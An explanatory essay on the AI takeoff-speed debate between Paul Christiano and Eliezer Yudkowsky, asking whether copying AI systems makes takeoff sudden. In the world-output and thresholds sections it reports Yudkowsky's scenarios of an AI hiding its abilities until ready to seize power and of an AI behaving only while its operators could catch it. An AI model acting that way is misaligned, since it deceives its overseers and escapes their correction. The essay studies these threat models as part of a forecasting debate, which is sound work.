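# Does copying make AI takeoff sudden? Paul Christiano and the gradualist answer

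## What do gradualists deny about copyable AI, and what do they accept?

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some researchers expect a sudden break. Life would go on much as before until one project finished a system as able as a person, and soon afterwards that system or its successors would outclass humanity. *Gradualism* is the view that AI's abilities and effects will rise without such a break, though perhaps very fast. Part of the disagreement is about what follows from the fact that whoever has a program can run it on many machines at once.

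Here, a *copy* is one running instance of a trained AI system. During training, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, the system's parameters, until the system does its tasks well. The developer pays for this *training compute* once. After that, each copy needs only *running compute*, the computation for its own work. By contrast, every new doctor needs a separate medical education, and educating the ten-thousandth costs about as much as educating the first.

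Suppose, using invented numbers, that training takes six months and uses as much computation as a single copy would use in 100,000 years of work. When training ends, the same computers could run 200,000 copies at once. The real number of copies varies by system, and it is lower if each copy does a lot of computation before it answers.

Copies can also pool what they learn. Because they all have the same parameters, a developer can collect records of what thousands of copies did, train the system further on them, and send the new parameters to every machine. A surgeon who finds a better technique, by contrast, has to teach it to colleagues, who each have to practise it. *Pooled learning* is not automatic, though, because a copy's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it works, and customers may not want a developer to use their records.

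From these facts some people conclude that the first human-level system would become a vast workforce almost overnight. On the day the developer finishes it, there is one. Shortly afterwards there could be as many as the available computers can run. The name for this argument, *deployment scaling*, comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a collection of arguments by a research group that studies the future of AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.)

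Gradualists accept nearly all of this argument. They agree that copying is cheap and quick, and that a human-level system would spread fast if it were introduced into a world with nothing like it. But they deny that it will arrive in such a world, because they expect people to have already copied slightly weaker systems and put them to work in very large numbers.

### The participants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, which he calls *foom*. In this scenario, an AI improves itself to superintelligence, an ability far above any human's, in a very short time. Yudkowsky argued over a similar question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, as the writer Scott Alexander recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected the change to take decades, like the Industrial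 Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

Ten years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts still found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. She explained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she had begun to put the arguments in writing. AI Impacts published the collection on 23 February 2018. The group found none of the arguments for a sudden jump convincing, but it called the question open. Grace added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed with her.

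Paul Christiano had the same idea at the same time. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) came out a day later and made him the main spokesman for gradualism. By then he had spent about a year at OpenAI leading research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He stayed there until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stays out of all matters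 involving OpenAI.

On 14 September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky met in an online chat to work through their differences. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the exchange as one between a "soft takeoff" view and a "hard takeoff" view.

### A test in world output

In 2018, Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a sudden one. A takeoff is slow in his sense if world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects this to happen, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

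If growth is steady, a quantity that doubles in *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each year.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | about 2.8% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row shows the present. In 2022, Alexander put the doubling time of the world economy at about 25 years. At that pace, output grows by about 12% in four years, compared with 100% in Christiano's slow takeoff. Even the "slow" takeoff therefore has an annual growth rate nearly seven times today's.

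In this test, the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any growing economy would pass, since a four-year stretch containing most of a one-year doubling will usually show a doubling too. The 19% figure is only an average, so output could grow at the ordinary 2.8% for three years and by 84% in the fourth, and still double over the four. The companion condition rules this case out, because no eight-year doubling would have finished before output began to double within two years.

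*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which Christiano described the same expectation more loosely. He expected AI powerful enough for, say, 50% growth to come before AI powerful enough for 100% growth, and thought the gap would likely be "years rather than months or decades."

Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that the test marks a real difference between them, and he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first. But he did not share Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth climbs from 3% to 3,000% a year. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until an AI killed everyone. Alexander gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that output would be a poor guide to what AI can do. Regulators can keep useful systems off the market for years, and an AI planning to seize power would have reason to hide its abilities until it was ready. In either case,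 AI could improve smoothly with almost no effect on economic statistics. So if no four-year doubling came first, we still wouldn't know whether AI's abilities had jumped or only its effects.

Tom Davidson, who has built an economic model of takeoff, makes a similar distinction in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He separates capabilities takeoff, how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, how quickly its effects grow in some part of the world. Christiano's test measures impact, which depends much more than abilities do on deployment decisions and various bottlenecks.

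### Breaks, speeds and dates

People also use "fast takeoff" to answer three different questions: whether progress breaks from its trend, how fast it is, and when it comes.

AI Impacts uses *discontinuity* to mean a break from trend, in which a single advance puts some measure well above where its past progress would have led. The group gives the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, it sees a discontinuity worth a bit over five years in a record of chess programs' playing strength in 2007. By this definition, a curve can be very steep without having a discontinuity.

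Davidson's model is a good example of a takeoff that is fast but continuous. As Alexander reported in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the model predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Alexander compared this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Davidson thinks takeoff could last less than a year without any discontinuity.

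Christiano's gradualism has always been of this steep kind. He called AI "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing", a line that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also quotes. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so growth can go from slow to explosive within a few years without departing from the trend.

The date of takeoff is also separate from how sudden it is. Someone could expect a smooth takeoff in 2027 or a sudden one in 2070. Christiano's recent forecasts have alarmed people mostly because of their dates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published in September, he wrote that AI might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that a rapid intelligence explosion could follow. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over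 the next year and 15% over three. By November, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), his figure for an AI takeover within a year was nearer 10%. He also gave about one chance in three that superintelligence would exist within a year if developers did not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he was influenced partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

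Christiano also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth." He had just predicted that people would have to slow the process down somehow, and he was talking about how the world would get through it, not about a jump in AI's abilities. These remarks therefore don't show that he has converted to Yudkowsky's side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judged that Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

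The new dates fit poorly with Christiano's old test. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and world output immediately began to double every year, the takeoff would count as fast by that test, because no eight-year doubling could have come first. This could happen even if each generation of AI had been only a little better than the last.

### Larger effects, sooner

Christiano thinks that weaker AI systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. So although "slow takeoff" sounds like a forecast that AI will matter less, or later, it means that AI has larger effects before superintelligence. On the sudden view, those weaker systems have minor effects by comparison, and the world still looks fairly normal when superintelligence appears.

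Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He pointed out that people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later than he does, counting from the present. The effects come "sooner" only when one counts back from superintelligence, and the two sides expect superintelligence at different dates, depending on how hard they think the problem is.

Yudkowsky is right that the forecasts people actually make differ about the difficulty of AI research as well as the shape of the curve. But the claim that a gradual takeoff comes earlier still holds if that difficulty is held constant. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* works through this case. If AI somewhat below human level already speeds up research somewhat, reaching human level takes less time, so a gradual takeoff both starts and arrives earlier.

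The practical difference lies in the years before superintelligence. Alexander explains that in a gradual takeoff, governments and companies would see that something enormous was under way, and researchers could test their safety methods on systems slightly below human level. Many competing actors would shape the outcome, in the usual disorganized way. A sudden takeoff would give little warning, so researchers would need to have safety methods ready without having tried them. Whoever had the first system would also control what came next, if they could control the system.

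The two sides are much closer on what happens once human-level AI exists. In an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano said that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would by then have "exploded", and that the main dispute was over what comes before. He also told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so Alexander, writing in 2022, called him the holder of the gradualist torch only in a relative sense. This is separate from the one-in-three estimate that Christiano gave Patel in 2026, which was about the takeoff's date rather than its shape.

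## Why would copying enlarge a jump but not cause one?

The first unit of almost any product takes a great deal of work, and each later unit takes much less. Additional copies of software cost almost nothing. In its reply to the deployment scaling argument, AI Impacts pointed out that if cheap copying were enough to produce discontinuities, people would see them everywhere.

The group thinks copying doesn't cause a jump because a new product usually replaces one that was slightly worse and already widespread. It gives the example of a company that writes a better audio player. The company can put it on millions of machines, but those machines already have audio players, so each owner gains only the improvement over the old one. The old player also still works, so people are slow to switch.

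Gradualists accept that a human-level system released into the world of 2018 would have spread fast. But AI Impacts argued that the jump would have come from building a system far ahead of its predecessors, and that copying would only have made the effects larger.

AI Impacts discussed a more specific version of the argument under the heading "Train vs. test". Developers use computation to search for a good design, train a system, and then run it. People tend to think the search takes far more computation than the training, and the training far more than the running. If so, a developer that has just trained a successful system will have enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. The group again answered that these copies would replace somewhat worse software, but it was less sure this time that it had understood the strongest form of the argument.

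Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* also has a section called "Train vs. test", but it says very little about copying. In it, he asked what other people could have trained a little earlier. If someone can raise a sum *X* to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months before, someone could have raised *X*/2 to train one that would merely transform it. Six months of enormous profits would have made that worthwhile. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* replies more briefly that before anyone scales up a powerful model, "someone will train a crappier model". AI Impacts, not Christiano, applied this reasoning to copies. When he did discuss huge numbers of copies, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He worried that people could no longer take the work back, not that the employees would appear suddenly.

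Yudkowsky replied to the *X*/2 argument in September 2021. He granted that if the technology, the abilities it produces and the world's response to them all change smoothly, someone should be able to get rich from a weaker version first, perhaps by selling a superhuman translator for six months. But he didn't see why that would matter, since the stronger system would still arrive and kill everyone. He also doubted that a version which "merely" transforms the world could exist for long, because a system that could do that quickly, despite resistance from bureaucracies, would already need abilities that could lead to foom. Finally, he thought Christiano had assumed that the earlier developer could control its most powerful system well enough to profit from it.

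### An example with numbers

Suppose *H* human researchers work in a field alongside *N* copies of an AI system, and each copy does a fraction *q* of one human's work. If everyone's work simply adds up, total research labour is *H* + *Nq*.

If 1,000 humans work alongside 1,000,000 copies, and each copy does a fraction *q* of one person's work, then at a *q* of 0.0005 the copies do as much as 500 people and the total is 1,500. Doubling *q* to 0.001 raises the total to 2,000, which is a third more. With the same number of copies, a leap in *q* from 0 to 1 raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001,000, about a thousandfold increase.

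More generally, if *q* grows by a factor *g* > 1, total labour grows by a factor (*H* + *gNq*)/(*H* + *Nq*). This is less than *g* as long as there are some humans, because the human part of the total isn't growing. So with *N* fixed, total labour never grows faster in percentage terms than *q*, however large *N* is.

A larger *N* does change when the growth comes. Suppose *q* doubles every year:

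| Year | *q* | Copies' work, in human researchers | Total labour | Rise over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 500 | 1,500 | |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.004 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.008 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

With only 1,000 copies, almost exactly the same totals would appear ten years later, because ten doublings multiply *q* by 1,024. Having a thousand times as many copies therefore shifts the whole curve ten years earlier without making it steeper. The copies match the humans when *q* equals *H*/*N*. To match them, each copy must be as good as a person if there are 1,000 copies, but only a thousandth as good if there are a million.

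So a large number of copies can support gradualism, because it gives weak systems large effects. But the example assumes that *q* rises smoothly, that the copies' work adds up, and that *N* doesn't increase suddenly.

### Does each copy's contribution rise smoothly?

Christiano's basic case is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as big an impact. Yudkowsky accepts that there will always be some precursor, but he thinks it could contain 95% of the technology and have very little of the impact.

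One of his examples is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of its activity, it has good reason to behave, because the operators would catch it. If it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so a slight improvement in its ability to hide changes its behaviour completely. Yudkowsky also pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time.

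These are examples of *thresholds*, levels of ability at which a small improvement greatly increases the effects. In the formula, *q* measures useful work rather than test scores, so it could stay near zero for years while the technology steadily improved. A million copies of a system with a *q* of zero do no useful work. If *q* then jumped, copying would multiply the jump by a million.

AI Impacts answered the general point about thresholds with an example about guns. Suppose today's guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would be willing to make the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times more to produce. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would barely jump, although the speed of guns might jump a lot. AI Impacts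 acknowledged that this argument was theoretical and that it did not know how well the evidence supports it.

The gun example fits AI rather badly. A gunmaker pays the extra cost for each gun, while an AI developer pays much of it once, during training. And anyone worried about an AI seizing power cares about what the AI can do. That corresponds to the speed of the bullet, which AI Impacts accepts can jump, and not to value for money.

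Christiano has a better answer in *Takeoff speeds*. If some general ability is extremely useful, designers will give up things like low cost or high speed to get it early. The first systems with that ability would be slow and expensive to run. Their owners could afford only a few copies at first, and the number would rise as the cost fell. This answer still requires that designers can anticipate the threshold and have some way to get the missing ability by accepting a higher cost.

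A related argument is that the important threshold is human ability. People do nearly all the world's mental work, so a system that went from slightly worse than them to slightly better might suddenly take over much of it. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times in different tasks. Copying does speed this up within a single task. Once a copy can do a translator's job more cheaply, for instance, its owner can run enough copies to do every such job. But the economy consists of a very large number of tasks, so many abrupt changes at different times could still add up to a fairly smooth change overall. AI Impacts said it would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow in some important dimension.

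### Can the number of copies leap?

The number of copies depends on whether they are worth running. Nobody would run a copy that costs $10 an hour and does $9 worth of work in that hour. If an upgrade raised the value to $11, running copies on every available machine might suddenly become profitable, and *N* could go from almost nothing to millions even though *q* had risen by less than a quarter.

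Some jobs are worth much more than others, however. The weaker system would already have been profitable for the most valuable ones, so *N* would normally grow as the copies became good enough for one kind of job after another. A sudden jump in *N* would require the copies to become good enough for many jobs at once, while a lot of suitable hardware was idle.

A developer could also run more copies by using computers that had been busy with training. If half its machines run copies and half train the next system, switching them all to running copies will only double *N*. To get a hundredfold leap this way, the developer must have been using no more than one machine in a hundred to run copies beforehand. That would be odd if copies were already profitable, but much less odd if the earlier systems were useless or the developer was keeping them secret.

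Yudkowsky described a bigger leap from enlarging one system instead of copying it. He wrote that a working artificial brain, unlike a human one, can be made 100 times as large by using 100 times as many graphics processors (the chips that run most AI), and that some of its thoughts could run 10,000 times as fast. In the formula, this raises *q*, not *N*. It may also use the hardware better than copying does. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 exchanges, argued in *AGIs as collectives* that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one brain fit together more efficiently.

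AI Impacts doubted that such an easy improvement would still be available, because if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using huge amounts of it by the time their systems reach any given level of ability. Christiano made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2021. He expected AI companies to be spending so much by that stage that the supply of skilled labour, rather than money, would limit them.

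This is a good reply as long as systems improve steadily with extra hardware from the beginning, because each developer then has a reason to add more at every stage. But Yudkowsky was imagining a design that doesn't work at all until someone finds the last piece, and nobody buys 100 times as much hardware for it before then. If the industry had already bought that hardware for other AI systems, the owner of the new design could quickly take over the hardware. So heavy spending beforehand makes a leap less likely if the new system is a better version of the old ones, but it could make the leap larger if the new system is a different kind of system.

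### How well do copies work together?

Copies of one system might work together much better than people do. The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of this cost arises because people want different things, so managers have to monitor employees and departments compete. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all trying to do what its chief executive wants, would avoid nearly all of that. Dai had earlier suggested that different AIs might merge their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices, but copies that all serve one person wouldn't need to. He thought some countries might put their whole economies under one AI, and said this could happen in a *slow* takeoff.

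By 2026, developers were already running large teams of copies. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (4 September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. One researcher directed dozens of agents (copies that can use tools and carry out long tasks), which wrote the proof in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

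Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents did it again in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the larger team used a third as many output tokens, the small pieces of text that models write in, and produced a proof a seventh as long. No researcher directed the team, and it had no specialized platform for dividing up the work.

The second, larger team was about nine times as fast. If there were, say, 50 agents in September, Anthropic had multiplied the number of copies by 20. But we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra copies helped, because the second team also ran a newer model and started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

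The agents also had trouble coordinating, even though they shared goals. In their early attempts at the September proof, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed which statements still needed proofs. When Anthropic later put about 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power. To reach 1,000 agents, Anthropic gave each one its own virtual machine and connected them all through a shared database.

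*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 unfamiliar computer games without instructions, some working alone and others sharing notes in a common folder. Five communicating copies finished 8% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five working separately. It would have taken 33 separate copies to match the team. In one game, a single copy failed in all 64 attempts, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

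So copies can achieve more together than the sum *Nq* would suggest. But Park and colleagues also found that with little computation, the overhead of coordinating outweighed the benefits. On a set of programming tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. On the games, a better model helped more than several communicating copies of a weaker one. Most of the games remained too hard for Sonnet 4.6 even in teams, while newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark.

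Anthropic's study of searching for software flaws also gave a mixed result. According to a Chinese-language account of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a coordinated group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while independent copies found 21 using 6.5 million. But the group searched much more widely, and in the area that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

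Some evidence also suggests that coordination gets harder when the agents' interests differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that do well when they treat each other as tools but stumble when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that group results were worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent serving everyone, in all four of their simulated settings. This fits Dai's argument, because his company avoids conflict by having every copy serve the same person.

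The futurist Naam (2026) concluded in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents mainly add speed, and that their help with harder problems quickly diminishes. We can't tell from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics alone how much the number of agents contributed, though many people credit a large swarm of them with the solution.

If Naam is right, a million copies may count as far fewer than a million in the formula. That would make any jump smaller, but it would also reduce the early effects of weak systems, on which gradualists rely. Better models may also be better at working in teams, which is a greater difficulty for gradualists. If a team's output rises with the square of *q*, for example, doubling *q* multiplies the copies' contribution by four. Total labour could then grow faster than *q*, contrary to the simple example. It would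 still grow smoothly if *q* did, unless teamwork has a threshold.

### Learning from every copy

Pooled learning is a harder case, because it lets the number of copies affect how quickly each one improves. Ngo expected developers to connect copies so they could share new knowledge. He added that a group of AIs could redesign how it works together, which is much easier than redesigning a brain. If a million copies learn from each other's work, *q* may grow faster than it would with a thousand. A larger *N* would then make the curve steeper as well as moving it forward.

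Pooling does not necessarily produce a jump in ability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system improves by 2% a month without pooling and by 10% a month with it. Over a year, it improves by about 27% in the first case and more than triples in the second. But the day after the developer switches pooling on, the system is hardly better than it was the day before, because only its rate of improvement has changed suddenly.

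So far, pooling seems to be arriving in stages. Park and colleagues let copies share discoveries while working on the same task. Martin described a team that began with lemmas from an earlier team's proof. The copies' parameters did not have to change in either case. When developers do train on the copies' records, they can start with just a few records.

A backlog of unused records could make the change more abrupt. A million copies working for a year would leave a million years' worth of records. If customers or regulators at first barred the developer from training on them and later allowed it, the developer could train the next version on all of them at once. That version might be far better than the last, depending on how much it could learn from the records that the developer couldn't teach it any other way.

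## Do technology and AI progress show sudden jumps?

If each new AI system replaces one that was nearly as good, even millions of copies of it will change little at first. This reply to the copying argument works only if new systems are usually just slightly better than their predecessors. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for advances that were far better than what came before.

### AI Impacts' survey

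AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses past records of a measure to estimate how fast it was improving. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years an advance would have taken at that rate, minus the years it actually took. If a measure had been growing by *r* units a year, and an advance takes it from *a* to *b* in *t* years, the discontinuity is (*b* − *a*)/*r* − *t* years. At two units a year, for example, getting from 600 to 800 would take 100 years, so an invention that does it in five years produces a discontinuity of 95 years. If past growth was exponential, the calculation assumes a constant percentage growth rate instead.

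In its later survey, AI Impacts counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and found none in chess between 1984 and 2018. The 2007 chess jump was too small to count, at a little over five years.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 38 trends. Ten events had each clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend, and another five had put one between 10 and 100 years ahead. A further 48 events also looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the researchers to be confident. These are the ten large, clear cases:

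| Advance | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second cable (1866) | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
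| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor (1987) | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these large, clear jumps, which accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This finding weakens AI Impacts' 2018 collection of arguments, which started from an "extremely low" rate of discontinuities and about five confirmed cases.

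Nuclear weapons are the most striking case. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and they needed a critical mass of material before a chain reaction would start.

The 1919 flight shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic non-stop. Grace calculated that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, aeroplanes could cross about four times as fast as the best liners, so 16 years of improvement appeared in the Atlantic speed record at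 once. As gradualists would expect, there had been worse aeroplanes before, but they could not make the crossing. Still, anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

### How the choice of cases and measures matters

The researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so their 32% is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Sempere looked at 50 technologies in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and judged that 12 (24%) had a big discontinuity. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

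Jumps were also much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A jump in one feature did not necessarily mean a better product overall. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, but the shells were small, the gun was inaccurate, and its barrel wore out quickly. Likewise, nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions. In the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its job, AI Impacts found no large jumps.

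Those six matter most for Christiano's argument, because he expects smooth progress in whatever developers are trying hardest to improve. But six is a small number, and for someone worried about an AI seizing power, the destructive power of one bomb may be a better comparison than the cost of an explosion.

The researchers also have to decide what curve to extrapolate. On the rounded figures for explosives, power doubled about every 500 years, and the atomic bomb added about 11 doublings, which put it some 5,600 years ahead of an exponential trend. If we extrapolate a straight line instead, it was about three million years ahead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic curve that fits warships of the period. Christiano thinks economic growth is hyperbolic, and extrapolating a hyperbolic curve could make a jump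 in AI look much smaller.

The survey leaves out measures that start from zero. The first roller coaster, for example, raised the number of roller coasters by infinitely many years' worth of past progress, but that jump is uninteresting. AI Impacts argued that if such a beginning were important, some broader measure with a longer history would jump too. For instance, an AI that could do research entirely without people should affect the total amount of research. That seems right, but we could not foresee the jump from the broader measure's smooth history.

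Only two of the trends concerned AI. One was chess, and the other was image recognition, which the neural network AlexNet made much more accurate in 2012. Grace estimated that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, but the contest it won had very few past results to extrapolate from.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a sudden jump is human evolution. Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages splitting. In 2021 he wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but not 10% of our impact on the environment.

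Ngo quotes Christiano's answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore have been available without being selected for. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements as they go along.

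Yudkowsky thinks the case still shows what designs are possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an animal suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He infers that for some possible minds, a small change in design brings a huge gain in ability, and that AI researchers could find a similar change. He accused Christiano of setting aside the one example we have and relying on an intuition that progress is smooth.

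Ngo thought Christiano's answer was plausible but far from fully convincing. He doubted that culture would have helped chimpanzees much. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong, compared with about twenty at 95%. So a modest improvement in copying could suddenly make culture worthwhile, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along.

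Ngo's other doubt was about AI researchers, who may miss simple improvements as evolution did. Many dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. Training algorithms also work out most of the details of modern systems, so developers may not know which ability is missing or how to train for it. If they find the missing idea late, when they have far more computing power, the jump could be larger. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

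Pope gives another reason to discount the precedent in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* When most animals die, everything they learned is lost, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Culture partly freed humans from this limit. AI developers have never faced it, since every copy of a system starts with whatever its training put into the parameters. They therefore can't get the same sudden gain by removing it, though there may be other bottlenecks.

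### Go, the Wright Flyer and the atomic bomb

In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor AlphaZero was much stronger. Yudkowsky saw this as a break in the trend by a system with little new technology.

In September 2021, Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero had been about five years ahead of trend. He measured progress in stones, the unit for handicaps in Go, which Yudkowsky suspected made the leap look smaller. Christiano then tried using ratings. DeepMind rated AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and allowed for some inflation in the ratings of programs that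 play against themselves. His final best guess was "probably 10 years", which he admitted was a lot bigger than five.

Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was at about AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. He explained that hardly anyone had been investing in better Go programs, which left a lot of easy progress for a rich company to make. He expects such jumps to become rarer as a field attracts more money and people.

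This is a reasonable explanation of Go, but it makes gradualism depend on where the decisive advance comes from. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view assumed that world-changing AI would come from a crowded field, and Christiano agreed that it did. So a neglected approach that suddenly worked could still produce a jump.

The two men also disagreed about the Wright Flyer. Yudkowsky granted that the brothers had built earlier prototypes, but said these weren't simply machines that flew 80% slower. Christiano thought the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation became more like an ordinary industry as it improved.

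Christiano found the atomic bomb harder to fit into this pattern, and called it "the outer limit of what looks plausible" for AI. Yudkowsky remarked that one could surely find some graph on which even the bomb looked like business as usual. Christiano replied that the bomb was still far less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. He thought nuclear weapons would have needed a few more years and tens of billions of dollars more to deliver significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar. Readers had a similar argument in the comments on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. One stressed how long it took to scale up uranium and plutonium production, while another objected to choosing the measure and the period to suit a narrative.

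Copying makes the atomic bomb a more worrying precedent for AI. Each additional bomb required scarce material, which gave the world some time to adjust. If an AI were as far ahead of its predecessors as the bomb was, its owner could run as many copies as the available hardware allowed.

### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky could each explain the past, so Christiano pressed for forecasts, but they had trouble finding any on which they disagreed. For example, Yudkowsky suggested that a $10 trillion training run would be more likely if Christiano were right, but Christiano did not expect one before the world had faced the danger from AI.

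In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought that a new program, EfficientZero, might flatly contradict Christiano's view because it had learned to play Atari video games from very little experience. The writer Gwern then estimated that it needed about a quarter as much experience as the earlier system. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements, so he did not consider another fourfold improvement extraordinary. DeepMind soon published similar results. Yudkowsky conceded the point, though both men considered it a small one.

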